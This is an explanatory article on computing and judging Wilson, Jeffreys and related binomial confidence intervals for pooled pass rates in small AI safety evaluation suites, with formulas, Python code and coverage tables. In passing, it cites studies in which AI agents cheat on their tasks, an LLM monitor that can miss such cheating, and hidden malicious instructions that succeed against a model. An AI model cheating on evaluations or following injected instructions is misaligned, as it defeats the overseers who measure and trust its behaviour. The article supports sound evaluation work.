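# Wilson and Jeffreys intervals for pooled pass rates on small AI safety evaluation suites

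## What a pooled pass rate is and what its interval claims

A pooled pass rate is the share of all test runs that an AI model passed, with every run counting equally whichever test it came from. AI developers, government institutes and private testing firms publish such rates when they check models for unsafe behaviour, such as an agent cheating on its task or a chatbot helping with a chemical weapon. Their test suites are often small, perhaps a few dozen tests run several times each, and luck alone can then move the rate by several percentage points. So evaluators put an interval around the rate, as in "5% of runs failed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 8%".

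Statisticians have several ways to calculate that interval from just the number of passes and failures. For small counts, they often recommend the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, and the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method named after Harold Jeffreys. Both treat the count as if it came from separate tosses of a single biased coin. Ten runs of the same test don't obviously fit that assumption, and much of the trouble with pooled intervals comes from relying on it.

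### Items, runs and the sum

An *item* is one test case, which may be a prompt, a scenario or a task. A *run*, or trial, is one attempt by the model at one item, and it ends in a pass or a failure. A *test set* is a group of items with a single purpose, and a suite may contain several test sets.

Evaluators repeat items because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Most of that variation comes from deliberate randomness in how the model picks its words, which a setting called temperature controls. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation, because the way a provider's servers batch requests can still change the output. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes this point and advises running several trials per item, as many as the budget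 sensibly allows. The guidance is mainly for tests of what models can do and does not cover tests of how they are inclined to behave, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

Each run must then be reduced to a yes or a no, even when a long agent task involves hundreds of actions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes using a second language model as a monitor. The monitor reads a trajectory, the full sequence of the tested model's reasoning and actions, and labels whether the model cheated at any point. AISI reports the percentage of trajectories with an attempt to cheat, and treats it as a lower bound because the monitor can miss cases.

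The choice of scoring rule can affect a pass rate more than chance does. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5% when any correct answer counted and 26.1% when only honestly obtained answers counted. An interval around 41.5% would not reflect that gap, because it covers only chance variation under the scoring rule the evaluator has chosen.

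After scoring the runs, the evaluator adds up the failures across all items. If a suite has J items and each is run m times, there are n = J × m runs in total. If x of them fail, the pooled failure rate is x/n and the pooled pass rate is one minus that. For example, if a suite has 20 items, each is run 10 times, and 10 of the 200 runs fail, the pooled failure rate is 5% and the pooled pass rate is 95%. Subtracting the endpoints of an interval for the failure rate from one gives an interval for the pass rate, so we only need to work with failures.

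An evaluator could also summarise such data by asking whether at least one of an item's runs succeeded, or by taking the majority verdict on each item, but the International Network warns that each choice measures something different. The average of the items' own rates is more similar to the pooled rate. For its benchmark on cheating, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the private testing firm Gray Swan, takes the share of runs in which the agent cheated in each of 25 scenarios and averages those shares. This average equals the pooled rate when every item has the same number of runs. When the numbers differ, an item with 30 runs has three times the weight of an item with 10 in the pooled rate but the same weight in the average. Such differences do occur in practice. For example, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its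 old agent logs for cheating and cautioned that they held different numbers of samples per task or model.

### The binomial model and its conditions

To get from a count to an interval one needs a model of how the count could have come out differently. The usual choice is the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of x failures in n runs as

C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where p is the true failure rate and C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n runs fail. With p = 5% and n = 200 the expected count is 10 and its standard deviation is about 3.1, so the evaluator would see between 7 and 13 failures roughly three times in four.

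The formula holds under four conditions:

- The evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance.
- Every run ends in one of exactly two ways.
- Every run has the same probability p of failing.
- The runs are independent, so that for someone who already knows p, the result of one run is no help in predicting another.

An evaluator can usually meet the first two conditions. The scoring rule allows only two outcomes, and the number of runs is fixed as long as nobody keeps adding runs until a failure turns up. Pooling puts the other two conditions in doubt because items differ. A model may pass nineteen items every time and fail the twentieth nearly every time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, make a similar objection to combining the parts of large benchmarks. They argue that results from different sub-tasks cannot be independent draws from one distribution,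 so evaluators should analyse each sub-task separately.

Which of the two conditions does not hold depends on whether the 20 items are treated as fixed or as a sample. If they are fixed, each with its own failure rate, the runs can be independent but have no common p. If they are a sample from a large stock of similar items, every run has the same chance of failing before anyone knows which items were drawn. But ten runs of one item tend to agree because they share whatever makes that item hard or easy, so the runs are not independent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the corresponding aims of measuring performance on exactly these questions and on the wider population of questions like them.

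### What the 95% refers to

If we repeated the whole evaluation thousands of times and calculated an interval from each set of results, the share of intervals that contained the true rate would be the interval method's *coverage*. The 95% in "95% interval" is the nominal level, the coverage users expect. Actual coverage can be higher or lower, depending on the number of runs and the true rate. Nobody knows the true rate of a real model, so statisticians check coverage on simulated data. They pick a rate, generate many sets of results from it, and count how many of the resulting intervals contain it.

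The 95% in a *confidence interval* comes from this kind of repetition and describes the procedure rather than any single interval. Once an evaluator has calculated an interval of 2% to 8%, the true rate is either inside it or outside it, and the theory assigns no probability to either case. A *credible interval* is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior distribution, which spreads probability over the possible rates before the evaluator sees any data, and updates it with the observed counts to get the posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior, so an evaluator who accepts the prior can say that the true rate lies in that range with 95% probability. The Wilson interval is a confidence interval and the Jeffreys interval is a credible interval. Coverage is a fair test of both kinds, and Bowyer and colleagues use it to compare them.

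They also remark that people commonly read confidence intervals as credible intervals. The lay summary of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* makes a different mistake. It says that if one ran a benchmark many times, the model's score would fall inside the interval 95% of the time. That is a prediction about future scores, but the interval is about the true rate. A second score has its own noise, so when the estimates are roughly normal, it falls inside the first evaluation's 95% interval only about 83% of the time.

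### The textbook formula and where it breaks

Most introductory courses teach the interval that statisticians name after Abraham Wald. With p̂ = x/n for the observed rate, its limits are

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

For 10 failures in 200 runs, the 95% normal-approximation interval is 5% plus or minus 3 percentage points, or 2.0% to 8.0%. By the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper), the average of many independent results is close to normally distributed, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. The standard deviation of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which depends on the unknown true rate p, so the formula uses the observed rate p̂ instead.

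That substitution visibly distorts the interval when failures are few. If none of the 200 runs fails, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. It excludes every nonzero failure rate, even though a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 200 independent runs about 13% of the time. The interval also shrinks to a single point, 100%, when every run fails.

The other defect is that the limits can leave the range of possible rates. One failure in 20 runs gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%. Bowyer and colleagues state that a limit falls outside 0 to 1 exactly when p̂ or 1 − p̂ is below 1/(1 + n/z²), where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In any suite of 14 or more runs, one, two or three failures push the lower limit below zero, and four or more do not. Cutting the interval off at zero removes the negative values but cannot improve the coverage, because no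 true rate is negative.

Both defects turned up when Bowyer and colleagues applied the formula to real results from a 20-question test of how well models use software tools. They say such cases may be rare in practice and treat them mainly as a symptom of a wider failure in small samples. The cases are probably not rare in safety suites, where small samples and rates near zero are normal.

The suites are small because good items and good verdicts take a lot of work to produce. Bowyer and colleagues cite a dataset of 510 legal contracts that took law students and experienced attorneys an estimated $2 million worth of work to label, and a set of about 300 mathematics problems that needed more than 60 mathematicians. A safety scenario may require a working imitation of a company's computer system, plus someone to read what the agent did in it. Kouremetis's study contains 1,518 individually audited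 runs, one for each combination of 22 models, 23 tasks and three versions of the prompt, so a rate for one model under one prompt is based on only 23 runs.

The rates are extreme because safety tests look for behaviour that developers try to train out of their models. On Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. In the firm's public attack contest of November 2026, the most resistant model failed in 0.3% of attempts. At a true rate of 0.8%, a suite of 200 runs would produce one or two failures on average, and the Wald formula gives a negative lower limit for counts that small. Rates near 100% also occur. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that hidden malicious instructions had a 94.3% success rate against one Nvidia model when attackers had 15 attempts. It also reports that Anthropic's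 Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1% on the cheating benchmark, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the upper limit is more than six times the lower limit.

### Two suites with the same count

A better formula than Wald's can fix the zero widths and the negative limits, but it cannot recover how the failures were spread across items, which pooling discards. For example, the 10 failures in the earlier 200 runs could have come from ten of the 20 items failing once each (pattern A) or from one item failing all ten of its runs (pattern B). The pooled failure rate is 5% in both patterns. Every binomial interval, whether Wald, Wilson or Jeffreys, is also the same in both, because it uses only x and n.

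An engineer would treat the two logs differently, because pattern A looks like a small chance of failure spread over much of the suite, while pattern B looks like one specific weakness. Real results differ in the same way, though less sharply. NIST found that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both of two sets of reasoning problems, one about reading tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently from run to run than on the argument problems, and more of the variation was between questions.

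Coverage is defined over imagined repetitions of the whole evaluation, which the evaluator could repeat in two ways. One is to run the same 20 items another ten times each. In pattern B the failure count would probably be close to 10 again, with the same item failing and the rest passing, while in pattern A it could easily be 6 or 14. The other is to write 20 new items of the same kind. Pattern B's count is then the unstable one, because the new batch might contain no item like the bad one, or three of them, and the count could be 0 or 30. The binomial formula gives the same interval in all of these cases, so its width will be about right for some and too narrow or too wide for others.

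## How the two intervals are computed

The Wald interval shrinks to a point when there are no failures because its standard error is calculated from the observed pass rate. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but with the standard error calculated separately for each candidate pass rate. The limits of the Jeffreys interval come from a Bayesian posterior instead of a normal approximation.

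### The Wilson interval

One can build a confidence interval from a hypothesis test. One tests whether the data are compatible with each candidate value p for the true failure rate, and the interval is the set of all values that are not rejected.

The Wald interval comes from a test that measures the distance between p̂ and a possible true rate p in standard errors estimated at p̂. Suppose that one run in 20 fails, so p̂ is 5%, and we test a true rate of 20%. The standard error at 5% is 4.9 percentage points, so 20% is about three standard errors away and the test rejects it. But if the true rate were 20%, results would scatter more widely. The standard error at 20% is 8.9 points, so the observed 5% is only 1.7 standard errors away, and there is no good reason to exclude 20%. For a true rate of 25%, using the standard error at 25%, the distance is 2.07 standard errors, just over the 1.96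 cut-off. The upper limit should therefore lie between 20% and 25%, well above the 14.6% given by the Wald formula.

Statisticians call the version with the standard error at the candidate rate the score test. The interval built on it goes back to Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, and Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, set it beside its main rivals. The test keeps p whenever

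|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The unknown p is on both sides, so we square the inequality and collect the powers of p:

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0

The left side is a quadratic that opens upwards, so the values of p that satisfy the inequality are those between its two roots. The usual formula for the roots, with x written for np̂, gives the Wilson limits:

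(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √( x(n − x)/n + z²/4 )

With one failure in 20 runs and z² = 3.84, the first term is 2.92/23.84, or 12.25%, and the term after the ± sign is 11.36%. The limits are 0.9% and 23.6%.

Unlike the Wald interval, the Wilson interval always stays between 0 and 1 and never has zero width. Its quadratic equals np̂² at p = 0 and n(1 − p̂)² at p = 1, neither of which is negative, and it is zero or negative at p = p̂. One root therefore lies between 0 and p̂ and the other between p̂ and 1. The z²/4 under the square root keeps the width above zero. With no failures, the limits simplify to 0 and z²/(n + z²), so the upper limit is 16.1% for 20 runs.

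### The four extra trials

The centre of the Wilson interval is (x + z²/2)/(n + z²), which is the failure rate after adding z² imaginary trials to the data, half of them failures and half passes. At the 95% level, z² is 3.84, so this adds about two failures and two passes. The centre is therefore a weighted average of the observed rate and 1/2, in which 1/2 has a weight of z²/(n + z²). This weight is 16% in a suite of 20 runs and 2% in a suite of 200.

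The added trials come from the algebra, not from an assumption about the model under test. Their number is z², which depends on the confidence level, so a 99% interval adds about 6.6. They also make the interval lopsided around the observed rate. With one failure in 20, the upper limit of the 95% interval is 18.6 points above the observed 5% and the lower limit is only 4.1 points below it. This is reasonable because a rate near zero has far more room to be higher than lower.

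Like the centre, the width of the Wilson interval depends on a weighted average, as Alan Agresti and Brent Coull point out in a comment printed with the paper by Brown and colleagues. The variance inside the formula combines the variance of a single trial at the observed rate, p̂(1 − p̂), with the variance at a rate of 1/2, which is 1/4, using the same weights as the centre. This is why 20 passes in 20 trials still give an interval with some width.

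### The Jeffreys interval

The Bayesian calculation starts from a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters a and b. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

If each run fails with probability p, the probability of x failures in n runs is proportional, as a function of p, to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior density, which for a Beta(a, b) prior is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The exponents add, so the posterior is Beta(x + a, n − x + b), and a and b act like failures and passes counted before the evaluation.

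The Jeffreys prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), with density 1/(π√(p(1 − p))). It has the effect of adding half a failure and half a pass to the data, one trial in total, compared with Wilson's four. The density rises steeply towards 0 and 1, so the prior gives failure rates below 1% a probability of 6.4%, compared with 1% under a uniform prior.

After x failures the posterior is Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2), and the 95% Jeffreys interval runs from its 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile. These quantiles have no closed formula, so calculating them requires software or a table. One could instead use the shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior, but Brown and colleagues found that this version was harder to compute and had worse coverage.

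For one failure in 20 runs, the posterior is Beta(1.5, 19.5) and the interval is 0.5% to 21.1%. The posterior probability that the true failure rate is below 10% is about three-quarters.

The equal-tailed interval needs a special rule when every run passes or every run fails. With no failures in 20 runs, the 2.5% quantile is about 0.002%, so the plain interval would exclude any true failure rate below that, including zero. A model with a rate that low would pass all 20 runs almost every time, so the interval would almost always miss the true rate. Brown and colleagues therefore set the lower limit to 0 when x = 0 and the upper limit to 1 when x = n, and leave the other limit unchanged. After zero failures, the interval then holds 97.5% of the posterior, although people still call it a 95% interval.

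### Why Jeffreys chose that prior

An analyst who uses a uniform prior to express ignorance about a rate must also choose the scale on which the prior is uniform. Some analysts work with the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out the region near zero. Lecture notes from Duke University point out that a prior that is uniform on one scale is typically not uniform on another. If two evaluators express ignorance with uniform priors, one on the rate and the other on the log-odds, they would get different intervals from the same 20 runs.

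The second evaluator would also have a problem if no run failed. Spreading probability evenly over the log-odds is equivalent to using a prior on the rate proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932. The total area under this prior is infinite. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008) explain in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* that it has no proper posterior when x is 0 or n.

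Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give matching answers on every scale. Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, published it as a paper, and he worked it out again in his book *Theory of Probability*. The rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data can tell one value of the parameter from its neighbours. For the binomial the calculation is short, and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) sets it out. The log-likelihood is x log p + (n − x) log(1 − p), apart from a constant. Differentiate it twice and change the sign:

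x/p² + (n − x)/(1 − p)²

Then replace x by its expected value, np, and the sum becomes

I(p) = n / (p(1 − p))

The Fisher information is one over the variance of the observed rate. It is about 25 times larger at p = 1% than at p = 50%, because a given number of runs gives a much more precise estimate when the rate is near zero. Its square root is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the shape of the Beta(1/2, 1/2) density.

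Let φ be any smooth one-to-one function of p. The information on the new scale is I(φ) = I(p) × (dp/dφ)², so √I(φ) dφ = √I(p) dp. The rule therefore gives any range of rates the same prior probability whichever scale the analyst uses. On the log-odds scale, for example, dp/dφ is p(1 − p), so the prior density is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). This density is hump-shaped rather than U-shaped as it is on the p scale, but it describes the same beliefs.

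The Jeffreys prior is flat on one scale, arcsin(√p). On that scale, the estimate is about equally precise whatever the true rate is, with a standard deviation of roughly 1/(2√n). Malay Ghosh, another commentator on Brown and colleagues, uses this to explain why Jeffreys limits tend to behave well as confidence limits, even though they weren't designed for that.

Robert and colleagues find almost no motivation for Jeffreys's rule in *Theory of Probability* beyond the invariance argument, and they note that Jeffreys remarks elsewhere in the book that one may as well use the uniform prior for a proportion. Jeffreys liked the prior the rule gives for a single chance because it fell between the uniform prior and Haldane's, both of which he thought rather unsatisfactory, but he also wrote in the book that the need to transform a chance at all was not obvious. Ghosh doubts that estimating a proportion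 calls for the Jeffreys prior, since any symmetric Beta prior seems to do well. The Jeffreys prior also depends on the design of the experiment. If an evaluator kept running the model until it had failed a set number of times, the Fisher information would be different and so would the prior.

Jeffreys's warning about previous knowledge is probably the most relevant to safety testing. He meant his general rules as a starting point for someone who is ignorant, and said they would not be correct for someone using previous knowledge. An evaluator who has tested several earlier versions of a model already knows something about its failure rate. The usual reason for keeping the Jeffreys prior anyway is that it is a convention, so readers can reproduce the interval without arguing about anybody's opinion of the model.

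### Close relatives

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. For x failures in n runs, the upper limit is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would. With no failures in 20 runs, the upper limit solves (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 16.8%. In general, the limits are the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1) and the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is wider as a result.

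The mid-P version of Clopper–Pearson counts only half the probability of the observed result x in each tail, which makes the interval narrower. It also links Clopper–Pearson to Jeffreys. If fractional counts were allowed, the Jeffreys upper limit would be the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for x − 1/2 failures, and the Jeffreys lower limit would be the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for x + 1/2. Brown and colleagues use this to argue that the Jeffreys interval has a good frequentist motivation despite its Bayesian construction. The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval and is very close to the mid-P interval over most of the range. The match is poorer at zero failures, where mid-P gives an upper limit of 13.9% for 20 runs and Jeffreys gives 11.7%.

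**Uniform prior.** Beta(1, 1) is flat in p and gives the posterior Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). Bowyer and colleagues use this prior in their experiments and sample code. With equal tails and no special rule for x = 0 or x = n, zero failures in 20 runs gives a lower limit of 0.1%. This limit is above zero only because the interval cuts 2.5% off the bottom of a posterior that peaks at zero, but a reader could mistake it for evidence that the model sometimes fails.

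The **Agresti–Coull** interval puts the Wilson centre, p̃, into the Wald formula and replaces n with n + z². Agresti and Coull designed it for teaching, and at the 95% level students can remember it as "add two successes and two failures". It is never shorter than the Wilson interval, and its lower limit can still fall below zero.

Brown and colleagues also define modified versions of both intervals to improve coverage when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1. The modified Jeffreys interval uses the Clopper–Pearson upper limit at x = 0 and sets the lower limit to 0 at x = 1, with mirror-image changes at the other end. The modified Wilson interval reduces the lower limit for the smallest two or three nonzero counts. For one failure in 20, the limit drops from 0.9% to about 0.3%.

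### Worked limits

The table gives 95% limits for the failure rate, in per cent, for three results.

| Method | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | −4.6 to 14.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Wilson | 0 to 16.1 | 0.9 to 23.6 | 2.7 to 9.0 |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 11.7 | 0.5 to 21.1 | 2.6 to 8.7 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 16.8 | 0.1 to 24.9 | 2.4 to 9.0 |
| Mid-P | 0 to 13.9 | 0.3 to 22.3 | 2.6 to 8.7 |
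| Uniform prior | 0.1 to 16.1 | 1.2 to 23.8 | 2.8 to 9.0 |
| Agresti–Coull | −2.9 to 19.0 | −0.9 to 25.4 | 2.6 to 9.1 |

With 10 failures in 200 runs, the choice of method hardly matters, as long as it is not Wald's. With no failures in 20 runs, the Jeffreys upper limit is more than four percentage points below Wilson's. The Jeffreys prior makes very low failure rates fairly likely before any data are seen, and 20 passes do little to test that assumption. The uniform prior gives less weight to low rates, and its upper limit almost equals Wilson's. An evaluator who picks the method after seeing the data could therefore make a run of 20 passes look better, which is a good reason to name the method in advance.

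SciPy, the standard scientific library for the Python language, has functions for the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals. The Jeffreys interval takes a few more lines, with the special rule written out by hand:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta, binomtest

def wilson(x, n, level=0.95):
    ci = binomtest(x, n).proportion_ci(level, method="wilson")
    return ci.low, ci.high

def jeffreys(x, n, level=0.95):
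    tail = (1 - level) / 2
    posterior = beta(x + 0.5, n - x + 0.5)
    low = 0.0 if x == 0 else posterior.ppf(tail)
    high = 1.0 if x == n else posterior.ppf(1 - tail)
    return low, high

for x, n in [(0, 20), (1, 20), (10, 200)]:
    print(x, n, wilson(x, n), jeffreys(x, n))
```

SciPy returns the Clopper–Pearson interval by default, so an analyst who omits the `method` argument will report a wider interval than intended. Replacing `0.5` with `1` in both places in the Jeffreys function gives the uniform-prior posterior. An analyst can check the Jeffreys function against the printed table in Brown and colleagues, which covers 7 to 30 runs and has the same limits for 20 runs. For larger suites, they give an approximation that needs only a pocket calculator, and for 10 failures in 200 runs it also gives 2.6% and 8.7%.

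Apart from the confidence level, both functions take only x and n, so the limits depend on what the analyst counts as a trial. In pattern B, one item of 20 accounts for all ten failures. An analyst who counts runs enters 10 failures in 200 and gets a Wilson interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. An analyst who scores each item once, since its ten runs all agree, enters 1 failure in 20 and gets 0.9% to 23.6%. The observed rate is 5% both times, but the second interval is between three and four times as wide. The Jeffreys interval widens by a similar factor because its prior describes a single failure rate shared by every run. A model with a separate rate for each item would need the counts for each item.

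## Coverage with few runs and with rates near zero or one

Even if every run were an independent trial with the same failure rate, none of these intervals would contain the true rate exactly 95% of the time. Part of the error comes from the formulas, and part arises because the number of failures must be a whole number. To show how large the error is, we assume for now that the binomial model is exactly right.

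### Adding up the counts that cover

Finding the coverage doesn't require a simulation. With n runs there are only n + 1 possible failure counts, and each has its own fixed interval. For a given true rate p, some of those intervals contain p and the others do not. The coverage at p is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain it:

coverage(p) = Σ C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed over every x whose interval contains p

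With 20 runs and a true failure rate of 5%, the probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four failures are 35.85%, 37.74%, 18.87%, 5.96% and 1.33%. The Wilson intervals for zero, one and two failures contain 5%, but the interval for three failures starts at 5.2%, so Wilson's coverage is the sum of the first three probabilities, 92.5%. The Jeffreys interval for three failures starts at 4.4% and so contains 5%, which raises coverage to 98.4%. The Wald interval for zero failures is the single point 0%, which excludes 5%. The Wald intervals for one to four failures contain 5%, so Wald's coverage is 63.9%.

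A few lines of Python do the same sum for the `wilson` and `jeffreys` functions given earlier:

```python
from scipy.stats import binom

def coverage(interval, n, p):
    total = 0.0
    for x in range(n + 1):
        low, high = interval(x, n)
        if low <= p <= high:
            total += binom.pmf(x, n, p)
    return total

print(coverage(wilson, 20, 0.05), coverage(jeffreys, 20, 0.05))
```

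### Why coverage jumps

If the true rate rises from 5% to 5.3%, the Wilson interval for three failures starts to contain it. Coverage jumps from 91.6% just below that interval's lower limit to 98.1% just above it. Coverage jumps at every limit of every interval, because the probability of a whole count enters or leaves the sum there, and it changes smoothly between limits. Brown and colleagues point out that coverage oscillates noticeably for any method that doesn't deliberately randomize its limits, though less for some methods than others.

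The Wald interval's coverage oscillates a lot, mostly below 95%. At a true rate of 50%, where the normal approximation should be most accurate, coverage is 95.1% with 17 runs, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. With 100 runs, it is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%. More runs can therefore make coverage worse, and nobody can tell from the data whether the true rate is one where coverage is close to 95%.

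Their most striking example has a true rate of 0.5%, which is realistic for a safety test. The Wald interval's coverage climbs slowly as the number of runs grows, reaches 94.5% at 591 runs, and drops to 79.2% at 592. The interval for a single failure in n runs extends up to about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% at 591 runs and just below it at 592. The interval for one failure then excludes the true rate, and coverage falls by the probability of seeing exactly one failure, about 15%. Coverage recovers to 94.8% by 953 runs and falls to 85.2% at 954, when the interval for two failures also excludes the true rate.

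Textbooks usually warn against the Wald interval when counts are small. A common rule allows it if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or at least 10 in stricter books. An evaluator cannot check this rule because it depends on the unknown p, and Brown and colleagues show that meeting it does not ensure adequate coverage. However large n is, some rates satisfy the rule but have coverage of no more than about 87.5% with the threshold at 5, or 92.6% with the threshold at 10. Raising the confidence level to 99% does not fix the problem. With 20 runs, the 99% Wald interval has an average coverage of 88.3%, and its coverage is below 99% at every true rate.

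For 40 runs or fewer, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) recommend either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval, depending on taste. Averaged over all true rates, both have coverage very close to 95% even in small samples, and their average lengths are nearly the same. For larger samples, they find these two and the Agresti–Coull interval comparable but prefer Agresti–Coull because it is the simplest to explain. Their more theoretical companion paper, *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions* (2002), reaches similar conclusions. It found that Wilson and Jeffreys coverage fluctuates around the nominal level, while Agresti–Coull coverage is somewhat higher and its intervals are longer.

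### Opposite errors near zero

An interval with good coverage on average over all true rates can still have poor coverage when the true rate is near zero or one, as it tends to be in safety evaluations. Coverage dips near zero for both the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, but for different reasons.

Wilson's deepest dip comes from its lower limit after one failure. For large n, the Wilson formula puts that limit at

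(1 + z²/2 − z√(1 + z²/4)) / n = 0.1765/n

If the true rate is just below this value, one or more failures put the whole interval above it. The interval then contains the true rate only when the evaluator sees no failures, which has probability e^(−0.1765), so coverage is 83.8%. A larger sample moves this dip closer to zero but doesn't make it shallower. Shallower dips occur just below 0.55/n and 1.02/n, the lower limits for two and three failures. For rates of 1/n and above, Wilson's coverage in large samples never falls below about 92%.

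For a suite of 20 runs, the Wilson interval's coverage is lowest when the true failure rate is just below 0.9%. At 0.8%, the rate at which the best model on Gray Swan's benchmark cheated, coverage would be 85.2%. In the other 14.8% of cases, the evaluator would see at least one failure and report an interval that lies wholly above the true failure rate.

The main problem with the Jeffreys interval is that its upper limit after zero failures is too low. In large samples the limit is about 2.5/n, compared with 3.84/n for Wilson. If the true failure rate is just above 2.5/n, all the runs pass about 8% of the time, and the Jeffreys interval then lies entirely below the true rate. An error in that direction should happen only 2.5% of the time. The corresponding probability for Wilson is about 2.1%.

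Suppose a model fails 5% of the time and an evaluator runs it 50 times. The model has a 7.7% chance of passing every run. If it does, the Jeffreys upper limit is 4.9%, so an evaluator who had to show a failure rate below 5% would wrongly clear the model. The Wilson upper limit is 7.1%. Some other failure counts also give Jeffreys intervals that miss the true failure rate, and across all possible counts the interval's coverage is 88.5%.

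The two dips in coverage have different consequences. If Wilson's lower limit is too high, it raises a false alarm about a model that very rarely fails, though in a small suite the overstatement may be too small to matter. If the Jeffreys upper limit is too low, it gives false reassurance. So for a suite meant to bound the rate of some harmful behaviour, Wilson is the better default when no run fails. Jeffreys is better for judging whether a single failure disproves a developer's claim of a very low failure rate.

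The errors reverse direction when the failure rate is near 100%, as when an attack almost always succeeds against a model and we count each success as a failure of the model. If the model resists one attempt, Wilson's upper limit can fall below the true failure rate, which understates the danger. If every attempt succeeds, the Jeffreys lower limit can be too high, which overstates the danger. In general, Wilson's errors near zero or one place the interval too close to the middle of the range, while the Jeffreys error when all runs have the same result places it too close to the nearer end.

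### The modified intervals

Brown and colleagues propose changes to these limits. For one, two or three failures, their modified Wilson interval replaces the lower limit with λ/n, where λ is the mean of a Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial well when failures are rare. λ is chosen so that the probability of a count smaller than the one observed is 95%, which gives 0.051, 0.355 and 0.818 for one, two and three failures. They recommend changing the limits for one and two failures in suites of fewer than 50 runs, and for all three counts in suites of 51 to about 100. After one failure, the interval then extends down to a failure rate of 0.051/n, at which the chance of seeing any failure is only 5%.

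After zero failures, the modified Jeffreys interval uses the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, roughly 3.7/n, which falls below the true failure rate at most 2.5% of the time, compared with about 8% for the ordinary Jeffreys limit. After one failure, it sets the lower limit to zero. This removes another, smaller dip in coverage at failure rates just below 0.11/n, where the ordinary Jeffreys interval has about 90% coverage.

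This table shows the exact coverage of the nominal 95% intervals for 20 runs, in per cent.

| True failure rate | Wald | Wilson | Modified Wilson | Jeffreys | Modified Jeffreys | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 14.8 | 85.2 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| 2% | 33.2 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| 5% | 63.9 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| 12% | 91.6 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 89.6 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
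| 50% | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 |

At a true rate of 50%, all six methods include the same counts, so their coverage is identical. At 0.8% and 12%, the modifications remove the dips and raise coverage above 95%. They don't change Wilson's 92.5% coverage at 5%, because that shortfall comes from the lower limit for three failures, which they don't modify.

In their reply to the commentators, Brown and colleagues accept that other modifications would have been possible. They defend the Wilson change because it replaces a normal approximation with a Poisson one where the Poisson is clearly more accurate, but they see no equally basic argument for the Jeffreys change. Agresti and Coull add that with fewer than 10 runs, the modified Jeffreys interval is on average longer than both the modified Wilson interval and the Agresti–Coull interval. Still, an evaluator who wants to keep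 the Jeffreys method for a suite with no failures has good reason to use the modified upper limit.

### One limit at a time

Coverage combines misses in both directions, but a deployment decision may depend on only one limit, usually the upper limit for the failure rate. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval should fall below the true rate 2.5% of the time, so on its own it is a 97.5% upper limit. An evaluator who wants a one-sided 95% upper limit would set it to fall below the true rate 5% of the time.

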